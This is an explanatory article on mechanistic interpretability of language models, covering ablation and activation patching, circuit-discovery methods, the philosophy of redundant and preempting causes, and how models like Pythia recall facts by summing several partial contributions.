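# When a Language Model Computes the Same Behaviour Through Several Mechanisms at Once

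## How researchers look for a mechanism inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually pick one behaviour that a language model performs reliably, such as recalling a capital city or adding two numbers, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Often more than one set of parts is involved. Two routes may each supply a portion of the answer, a memorised shortcut may run alongside a step-by-step inference, or a spare part may take over only after an experimenter disables the usual one. This complicates any argument of the form "we removed this part and the behaviour stopped", including some claims about the safety of AI systems.

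### From a prompt to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard design is the transformer. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), which starts off the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the original vector and all the layer outputs so far. The stream does no processing of its own (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

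Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the last word of a sentence gives each earlier position a weight, reads from those positions according to their weights, and writes the result into the last word's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and don't depend on one another. The MLP layer works on one position at a time, and its units, called neurons, add a vector to the stream when certain patterns are present in it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. "Component" means any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

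After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by an "unembedding" matrix, U, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes them probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out:

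logits = (token vector × U) + sum over heads of (head output × U) + sum over MLP layers of (MLP output × U)

Each component contributes directly to the score of each possible answer, and a researcher can calculate that contribution. A normalisation step rescales the stream before the final multiplication, so the split between components is exact only if the researcher holds that scale fixed. A component also affects the scores indirectly, because later heads and MLP layers take its output as input. They don't respond in proportion to that input, so removing one early head can change everything downstream of it.

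### A small task to practise on

Many of the experiments use one deliberately simple task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". A short rule solves the task: give the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

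Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The logit difference compares only the two names.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability or accuracy because components add to logits. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name, the wrong answer, by 1 will add 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model is doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Accuracy is riskier still when many components contribute, because the one that happens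 to change the model's answer looks like the whole mechanism and the others seem to do nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it detects components that make the right answer less likely. However, crude damage to a model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately as well.

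### Removing a part, or swapping it

The basic experiment is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what happens to the behaviour. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This can itself disrupt the model, since later components may depend on the usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name was repeated. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input, so the replacement is a value the model can produce.

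The values researchers use to replace a model's activations can decide the result. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct answer was known. The method recovered both programs perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from other inputs.

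Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a chosen second prompt, so it can target a specific piece of information. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one MLP layer's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Patching doesn't detect parts that only encode that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, because both prompts have these features. This selectivity is useful, but it means that a patching result only concerns the difference between the two prompts.

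Patching can run in two directions between an ordinary prompt, called clean, and an altered one, called corrupted. For IOI, a corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt makes Mary a better answer than John. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by putting its corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient by putting its clean activation into the corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour comes back.

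Noising and denoising can identify different components, as a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when A and B both work. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C needs only one of them. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone has no effect, because the other still carries the signal. An experimenter who only noised one component at a time would conclude in this second case that neither A nor B matters.

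Denoising can also mislead, because a late component's output in the clean run already depends on the clean outputs of earlier components. Copying that late output alone may restore the behaviour, even though the model can't do the task without the earlier components. To separate such cases, researchers use path patching, which changes what one component sends to one chosen recipient and leaves its other connections unchanged. It can distinguish a head that writes the answer directly from one that affects the answer through a later head.

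### Circuits and the ways to find them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given task. They represent the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLP layers are nodes, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this representation (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

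The usual test of a circuit is to leave its edges alone, feed corrupted values through every other edge, and see whether the model still does the task. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing discovery methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it recovers none of it.

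Faithfulness can be perfect while half the story is missing. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Either circuit on its own would be fully faithful. They therefore add a second criterion, completeness: the circuit and the full model should still match after the same parts have gone from both. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit's components, the gap

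|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. In the imagined model, let K be the whole of the first circuit. The circuit without K is empty and fails, the model without K still has its second circuit and succeeds, and the large gap exposes the omission. The trouble is that a circuit of only 20 components has more than a million subsets. Nobody checks them all, so in practice researchers sample some and search for bad cases, which can show that a circuit is incomplete but can't establish that it is complete.

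To find a circuit by hand, researchers start at the model's output and work backwards. Wang and colleagues first looked for the attention heads that directly affected the logits, then for the heads that fed into those. At each stage they examined where the heads attended and what they wrote to the residual stream. This takes a lot of skilled labour, so researchers now do most of the searching with three families of automatic methods.

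Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, tests edges one by one, working from the output back to the input. It cuts each edge and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the result depends on the threshold and the measure used, and the method tends to miss components that push the model away from the right answer.

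Testing every edge separately is slow, so a second family of methods estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, and scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails when the gradient is near zero at the clean input but a larger change in the activation would affect the output. Hanna and colleagues' refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, five in their experiments.

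The third approach learns the circuit through training. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge an adjustable value between fully corrupted and fully clean. They train all the values together to preserve the model's predictions while setting as many edges as possible to fully corrupted. They argue that ACDC and attribution scores, by contrast, neglect how edges interact. On a varied version of IOI in GPT-2 small, their circuit matched the next-best method's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. They also scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 3.88 million edges.

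Which family works best seems to depend on the setting. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, on open models of up to 8 billion parameters, one version of EAP-IG did best on average. It sometimes did better than the exact measurements it approximates. On IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5, circuits built from exact one-edge-at-a-time patching behaved very differently from the full model, while EAP-IG's circuits behaved almost the same as it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran the slow exact method on fewer examples, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing them together. The second can't be the full explanation, since a mask method that considers edges jointly didn't do best either. By contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than attribution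 did, in models trained to have few connections.

Researchers still often use attribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of small open models, scores nodes with either EAP-IG or RelP and takes the top 1% to 30%. RelP is a newer method that changes how gradients pass back through the model, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients.

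### Features and attribution graphs

Heads and whole MLP layers are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network to pick out features, which are directions in the model's activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained such networks to imitate the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They then drew attribution graphs, each showing how strongly the features active on a single prompt influence later features and the answer. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

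Such a graph can show parallel contributions without removing any part of the model, but it describes a stand-in for the model. With the largest imitation network in place, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Correction terms make the outputs match on any one prompt, but the stand-in could still produce them through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing features in the real model, and the results mostly agree. The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to particular positions. A route that is inactive on a prompt won't appear in that prompt's graph.

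### One behaviour, one mechanism

Most of this work assumes that a behaviour has one mechanism and that removing the mechanism will reveal it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers speak of "the IOI circuit" as though each model and task had a single stable circuit, when different runs of a search can return different ones.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the other half of the assumption to a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973. On this account, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Ablation and noising test for this dependence directly. But Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation, not necessary. For example, when two causes are each enough to produce an effect, the effect still happens if either one is removed,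 so the test misses both. Such cases can occur in transformers because dozens of components write into the same sum. Wang and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads took over after the researchers disabled the usual ones.

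## Three ways to have more than one cause: redundant, held in reserve, or added together

An effect does not always depend directly on its cause, so Lewis defined c as a cause of e if a chain of actual events runs from c to e and each event depends on the one before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how philosophers have tried to repair this definition for cases with more than one candidate cause. The same problems come up when researchers remove parts of a language model.

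### Two rocks and a bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes act at the same time and each would have been enough. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the breakage depends on neither throw, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

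Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, yet the breakage doesn't depend on her throw, because without it Billy's rock would have hit. Lewis's chains don't identify her throw as the cause either, because the bottle would still have shattered if her rock had vanished in mid-air.

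Contributions can add together only when the effect comes in amounts. If two people each pour a litre of water into a tank, removing either person leaves the tank with a litre less, whether or not the other pours. Each person's effect can therefore be measured separately, and the two effects sum.

Some cases fall in between. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have died without Jane's half. A recent definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern implies that Jane isn't a cause of his death, while two earlier ones by Halpern and Judea Pearl imply that she is. Under the newer definition, Jane would be a cause if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, which seems irrelevant to what Jane did. Dyrkolbotn proposes counting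 anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause, since any cutoff between 1% and 99% of a dose would be arbitrary. This approach suits language models because researchers can measure contributions in them.

To tell Suzy's throw from Billy's, philosophers write the story as a set of equations:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws AND Suzy's rock does not hit
- the bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits OR Billy's rock hits

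If we remove Suzy's throw, the bottle still shatters, because Billy's rock hits it instead. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we can hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw again. This time the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we apply the same test to Billy, holding fixed that Suzy's rock hits, the bottle shatters with or without his throw, so the test does not count his throw as a cause.

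Freezing Billy's rock doesn't work for overdetermination, because his rock also hit. The outcome depends on Suzy only if we suppose that Billy never threw. In a language model, deleting a throw corresponds to ablating a component, and freezing Billy's rock corresponds to holding another component at the value it had in the intact run.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller argues that experiments that remove one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Simultaneous causes of the same event may be rare in everyday life, but a layer with n neurons has n of them, and some probably have similar effects. He also points out that engineers can prune many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance. This second point is weaker evidence of redundancy, since a part might be removable because it does nothing.

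In his central example, two neurons both excite a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activity nearly to its maximum, so adding the other makes little difference. A researcher who ablates them one at a time sees two small effects and may conclude that neither neuron matters.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let components A and B both send a signal to a component C, whose output is the sum of the two signals up to a ceiling of 4. With no signal at all, the model slightly prefers the wrong answer:

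logit difference = −1 + min(A + B, 4)

Ablating a component sets its signal to 0. The last column of the table shows the result of ablating A while freezing B at its value from the intact run.

| Case | Signals in the intact run | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Without A, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | A = 4, B = 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Preemption, full backup | A = 4, B = 0 (B rises to 4 without A) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
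| Preemption, partial backup | A = 4, B = 0 (B rises to 2.8 without A) | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Additive | A = 2, B = 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model behaves the same way in all four cases when it is intact, and also when both components are ablated. Only ablating one component at a time can distinguish the cases, and even these single ablations give the same numbers for overdetermination and full-backup preemption.

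Measuring only accuracy hides the remaining differences between the rows. The model answers correctly whenever the logit difference is above zero, so in every row it is right unless both A and B are removed. By this measure, the additive model looks perfectly redundant. Measuring the logit difference shows that each of its components contributes 2, and that losing one cuts the odds in favour of the right answer from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

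Probabilities can also hide contributions, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that even log-probabilities barely rise once the right answer is the model's top guess. A researcher who finds redundancy therefore has to check whether it comes from the model or the metric.

We can compare these cases by taking the drop from removing both components and subtracting the sum of the two separate drops. The result is 0 in the additive case, because each component has the same effect with or without the other. It is 4 for overdetermination and for a full backup, and 2.8 for the partial backup. It would be negative if the model needed both components to produce any effect, because removing either one would eliminate the whole effect.

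The Jane and Julie case also has an equivalent here. Suppose A sends 2 and B sends 4. Removing A leaves the logit difference at 3, while removing B lowers it to 1. A seems to contribute nothing, though it would raise the logit difference by 2 if B sent nothing. Ablating one component at a time can therefore reveal one of two contributing causes and miss the other.

### Whether ablation finds the first cause in preemption

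Mueller thinks preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination. On his account, a simple ablation would find the component that normally produces the behaviour, and only its backup would stay hidden until someone ablated the first. His examples are the backup heads in GPT-2 small and the "Hydra effect", a similar recovery after ablation.

This claim is not true in general. With a full backup, removing A leaves the logit difference at 3, so the ablation doesn't reveal A or its backup. The original rock-throwing story has the same structure. In Dyrkolbotn's formal model of it, changing Suzy's throw alone doesn't change the outcome, and neither does changing whether her rock hits.

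Mueller's claim does hold if the backup is incomplete, and the evidence suggests that real backups often are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from the Hydra effect work that later components restored about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed. They consider the remaining 30% relatively large. The partial backup in the table also restores 70%, so ablating A, which contributes 4, lowers the logit difference by 1.2. A researcher would notice that drop unless the threshold for including a component in the circuit was higher than 1.2.

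The other way to find A is to measure its direct effect by freezing B while ablating A. The logit difference then falls to −1 for either kind of backup, and the size of that fall is A's whole contribution. If a component writes straight to the output, researchers can calculate its contribution from the logits without ablating anything. But if it acts through later layers, as A acts through C, they have to let that route respond while blocking the backup's response, so they need some idea of where the backup is.

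Freezing also separates preemption from overdetermination, which plain ablation could not do. If B was already sending a full signal, freezing it at that level keeps the answer intact. Dyrkolbotn argues that preemption requires proof, and that a factor that could have made the difference should count as a cause unless something in the model shows it was blocked. The proof in Billy's case is that his rock did not hit, and in component B's case it is a signal of 0 in the intact run. Researchers who ablate A and find that the model then relies on B have learned that B can do the task, but they can't yet call it a backup, because it may have been contributing all along.

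### Two objections to Mueller

Mueller argues that the components researchers miss may not be random. This is his response to anyone who would accept missing a few because the number of possible combinations is so large. If models encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds in particular and bias the overall picture of the model. He offers this as a possibility and has not measured how large the bias is. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that the missing parts resemble the ones researchers found.

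The other objection is that these puzzles come from treating causes as all-or-nothing, whereas neural networks are continuous and researchers can measure partial effects. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle. But a set of components that each push a later one to a similar value would still be hard to find one at a time. Researchers also tend to make their continuous measurements binary again by keeping only the components above some threshold.

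The worked example suggests that the objection is partly right. A continuous measure completely solves the additive case and often the partial-backup case. It doesn't help with overdetermination or a full backup, where ablating any one mechanism alone has a measured effect of exactly zero.

Since testing every combination is impractical, Mueller suggests searches that need fewer tests. For preemption, researchers can ablate the components they already know about and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination, they have no known component to start from, because ablating any one member of the set alone doesn't change the behaviour. He therefore also recommends injecting a high activation into a component when it is inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. In the overdetermined case above, setting A to 4 while B is inactive raises the logit difference from −1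 to 3, which reveals A's effect.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these structures as logic gates. Each gate has one receiving component and usually several senders. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are present. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes independently, so removing one reduces the receiver's effect and removing two reduces it further.

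They built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that output constant values. The gates differ only in the size of one head's output and the function applied to x, the sum of the two heads' outputs. ReLU is a standard function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

| Gate | Function | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
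| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The first two rows show the same asymmetry as the earlier toy case. Of these two gates, noising changes only the AND gate's output, because it goes from both heads to one, and denoising changes only the OR gate's, because it goes from neither head to one. Both procedures find the ADDER gate's heads, since each head changes the output regardless of whether the other is present.

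Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too. This works for predicting which ablations will break the behaviour, but it's misleading about denoising. Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run, so it copies nothing useful from a backup that was inactive in that run. In the worked example, the copied value of B would be 0. Denoising can therefore find redundant components that were all active, but finding a dormant backup requires ablating the main component first or giving the backup an activation it didn't have in the clean run.

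Most automatic discovery methods rely on noising, and Chen and colleagues show how each handles an OR gate. ACDC tests one edge, measures no change and permanently removes it. The other edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which edge remains. Edge pruning also keeps one edge, but the starting values of its training determine which. Edge attribution patching scores every edge while all the others are in place, so it misses both.

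Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge, and just one edge from each OR gate. So researchers who look for small, faithful circuits will tend to discard redundant routes. Different runs can keep different edges, which may explain some of the variation between them. When Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds on GPT-2 small, adding denoising to the usual noising made the results more consistent. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 for edge pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching.

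Chen and colleagues also used the two procedures to sort edges. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges that led to the same receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

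In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name fed into one head that steers later attention away from that name. AND gates usually combined different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output in every task and with every search method tested.

The labels are less certain than the definitions. If the denoising search returns fewer edges than the noising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. If it returns more, some will look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues address this by making the two circuits the same size, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee correct labels. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of each type, while edge pruning found far more ADDER edges. We can therefore infer little from the counts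 alone about how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small.

### Copies, alternatives and divided work

Two components can be interchangeable on a task because they are copies of each other, or because they compute different things that lead to the same answer. Biologists use "redundancy" for identical parts with identical functions and "degeneracy" for different structures that can perform the same function. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* credits Edelman and Gally with introducing "degeneracy" for cells in 2001. For example, cells can produce the energy-carrying molecule ATP by two chemical routes that differ in efficiency and by-products.

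*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat that has sails and oars with one that has two engines. Either boat can keep moving after losing one means of propulsion. But the oars still work if the wind drops, whereas a fuel fault would stop both engines. *Networked buffering* calls parts degenerate, rather than purely redundant, if they respond alike under some conditions and differently under others.

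Mueller gives a hypothetical example for language models. One neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both excite a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may look interchangeable even though they respond to different terms. He also discusses a real case from Pythia-70M, a very small open model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found what seemed to be one coherent behaviour, but it combined two mechanisms. One promotes the next item in any ordered list, and the other copies earlier list elements from the same text.

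Ablations on the original prompts can't distinguish copies from alternatives, because both would give the same result in every row of the earlier table. Researchers have to look at what each component responds to, or find inputs where the two computations should give different answers.

Only one mechanism may also work on any given input, with researchers seeing several because they average over many inputs. Suppose A alone produces the behaviour on half the prompts, B alone produces it on the other half, and neither has a backup. The average logit difference is 3 when the model is intact, 1 without A, 1 without B and −1 without both. These averages are the same as in the additive case, and freezing B doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Accuracy is more informative here, because removing A leaves an additive model right on every prompt but makes the divided model wrong on half of them.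 Looking at the logit differences prompt by prompt would show which case applies.

### Overdetermination in real models

In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were examples of preemption and evidence that redundancy in a looser sense was common. He thought that when several components in a network have the same effect, their contributions generally add together, so each has a measurable effect that ablation can find. This considerably weakens his own argument, because although single ablations miss fully redundant causes, it was unclear how often models have them.

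Chen and colleagues' OR gates are some evidence of true overdetermination in language models. Denoising copies activations from the clean run, so the edges it finds were already carrying a usable signal during the normal task, unlike the output of a dormant backup. However, the gates come from GPT-2 small, the redundancy is in the input to one internal component and not necessarily in the final answer, and removing a single edge had a small effect rather than none. A saturating sum, like the one in the worked example, could produce the same results with any degree of overlap between the senders.

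## Recalling a fact: several partial contributions summed into one answer

To complete "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a language model has to combine what it has stored about the Colosseum with the request for a country. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) argues that models mostly do this by addition. Some components raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, others raise the scores of countries, and "Italy" has the highest total because both groups raise its score.

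They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, and it usually ranked first. They calculated each attention head's direct contribution to every word's logit, then split that contribution into the part that came from reading the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part that came from reading the relation ("is in the country of").

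### The four mechanisms

Recall begins at the last token of the Colosseum's name, where early MLP layers add stored facts about the building to the residual stream. That position can't receive information from later words, including the relation, so these layers can't select the fact the prompt asks for. Four kinds of component then act at the final token, "of", where the model has to produce the answer.

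Subject heads attend to the subject and copy out facts about it. Chughtai and colleagues classify a head as a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much as the relation to the head's score for the right answer. One of these heads promotes "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum. Another promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. Subject heads often promote such facts regardless of the question, so the second head still boosts "basketball" when the question is which country Jordan is from. A few heads attended more to the subject when the answer was the type of fact they promote, but the examples all involved countries.

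Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. On a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the most important relation head promotes "territory" and "countries", along with England, France, Germany and Italy. To check that these heads don't depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. Performance didn't fall on average on sports prompts, but the logit difference fell slightly on country prompts.

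The remaining heads, called mixed heads, read from both the subject and the relation. On the Colosseum prompt, a mixed head in layer 23 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.30 from the relation. The relation's tokens can help raise this logit because earlier heads have copied information about the Colosseum to them. When the researchers blocked most of this copying, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth among the words that the head promoted from the relation.

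The MLP layers at the final token behave like relation heads, but promote a wider range of words. For the Eiffel Tower, their highest-scoring words include Niger, Georgia and Haiti, and they don't promote France in particular. For some relations, the layers also affect the answer indirectly, in a way that depends on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain this effect.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit (measured relative to the average word), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered that logit.

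### How the sum selects an answer

The numbers below are invented, but each row follows the pattern of one mechanism.

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | France | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mixed heads | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| MLP layers | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

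Italy has the highest total even though no single mechanism ranks it first. This is because all four give it a fairly high score, while each of the other words scores well in only two rows. If the vocabulary contained only these words, Italy's probability would be 82%.

The real contributions are messier. On the Colosseum prompt, a mixed head in layer 26 adds 1.21 to "Rome" and 1.07 to "Italy", while the layer 23 head adds 0.94 and 1.26. Together they put "Italy" ahead by 2.33 to 2.14. The layer 23 head alone already ranks "Italy" first, but only 0.08 above "Italian". The model's final ranking, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, also looks like the result of a sum.

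A researcher who measures only a logit difference can miss half of this. In the table, the logit for Italy is 3.3 higher than the logit for France, and all of that difference comes from the subject and mixed heads, so the relation heads and MLP layers seem useless. The logit for Italy is also 1.9 higher than the logit for Rome, but in that comparison the subject and mixed heads seem useless. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier work on indirect object identification. Comparing "Mary" with "John" shows how GPT-2 small favours one name over the other, but not how it comes to predict a name rather than some other kind of word.

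### Whether this is redundancy

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate addition with a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the "true" score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. For 12 the total is 0.5, so the model answers "true". If we remove either circuit, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong.

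This model and the one in the earlier worked example both add two contributions. In the earlier example, either contribution alone was enough to keep the answer right, but here neither is. So an additive model may or may not have redundant routes to the answer, depending on whether each contribution alone is large and specific enough to put the right answer ahead of every rival.

In the Colosseum table, the subject heads and the mixed heads both supply information about the subject and can partly replace each other, but neither can replace the information that the answer should be a country. If we remove any one row, Italy still comes first, but its probability falls to about two thirds. If we remove both the subject heads and the mixed heads, the model has almost no information about the Colosseum and outputs "Kenya". If we remove the relation heads and the MLP layers, it outputs "Rome".

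The ablation results in Pythia-2.8b are similarly mixed. Chughtai and colleagues cut only each mechanism's direct path to the logits, to avoid the Hydra effect, which also occurs in factual recall. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The table shows three of the eight relations they report results for.

| Relation | Intact loss | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLP layers |
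|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

On country prompts, removing the relation heads lowers the probability of the right answer from about 60% (a loss of 0.51) to under 2%. These heads don't favour the right country, so the drop presumably occurs because words like "Rome" become more likely than the right answer. Removing the subject heads on sports prompts, or the relation heads on macronutrient prompts, raised the loss by less than a fifth, so Chughtai and colleagues' conclusion that removing any one mechanism significantly harms performance seems too strong for those two cases.

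These experiments also can't show that the mechanisms are independent. A transformer's architecture makes direct contributions to the logits add up even if the components influence one another earlier on. The swapping experiment with relation heads is better evidence of independence, but its result held less well in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. It stopped distinguishing between players when the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject.

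### How the additive account stands now

Later studies support the idea that the final token draws on both the subject and the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports large drops in recall after blocking the final token's attention to either one in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts. For facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that a date in the prompt reaches the answer both through the subject's tokens, which receive it early on, and through the final token, which receives it directly later.

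Information about the relation takes control of the answer at an earlier layer than information about the entity. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the final token's state from one prompt into another. For example, the state might come from a prompt asking for the language of Japan and be copied into one asking for the capital of France. Copying at a middle layer tended to produce "French", which combines the new relation with the old country. Copying at a late layer tended to produce "Japanese". The gap between the relation taking control and the country doing so was 10 to 16 layers.

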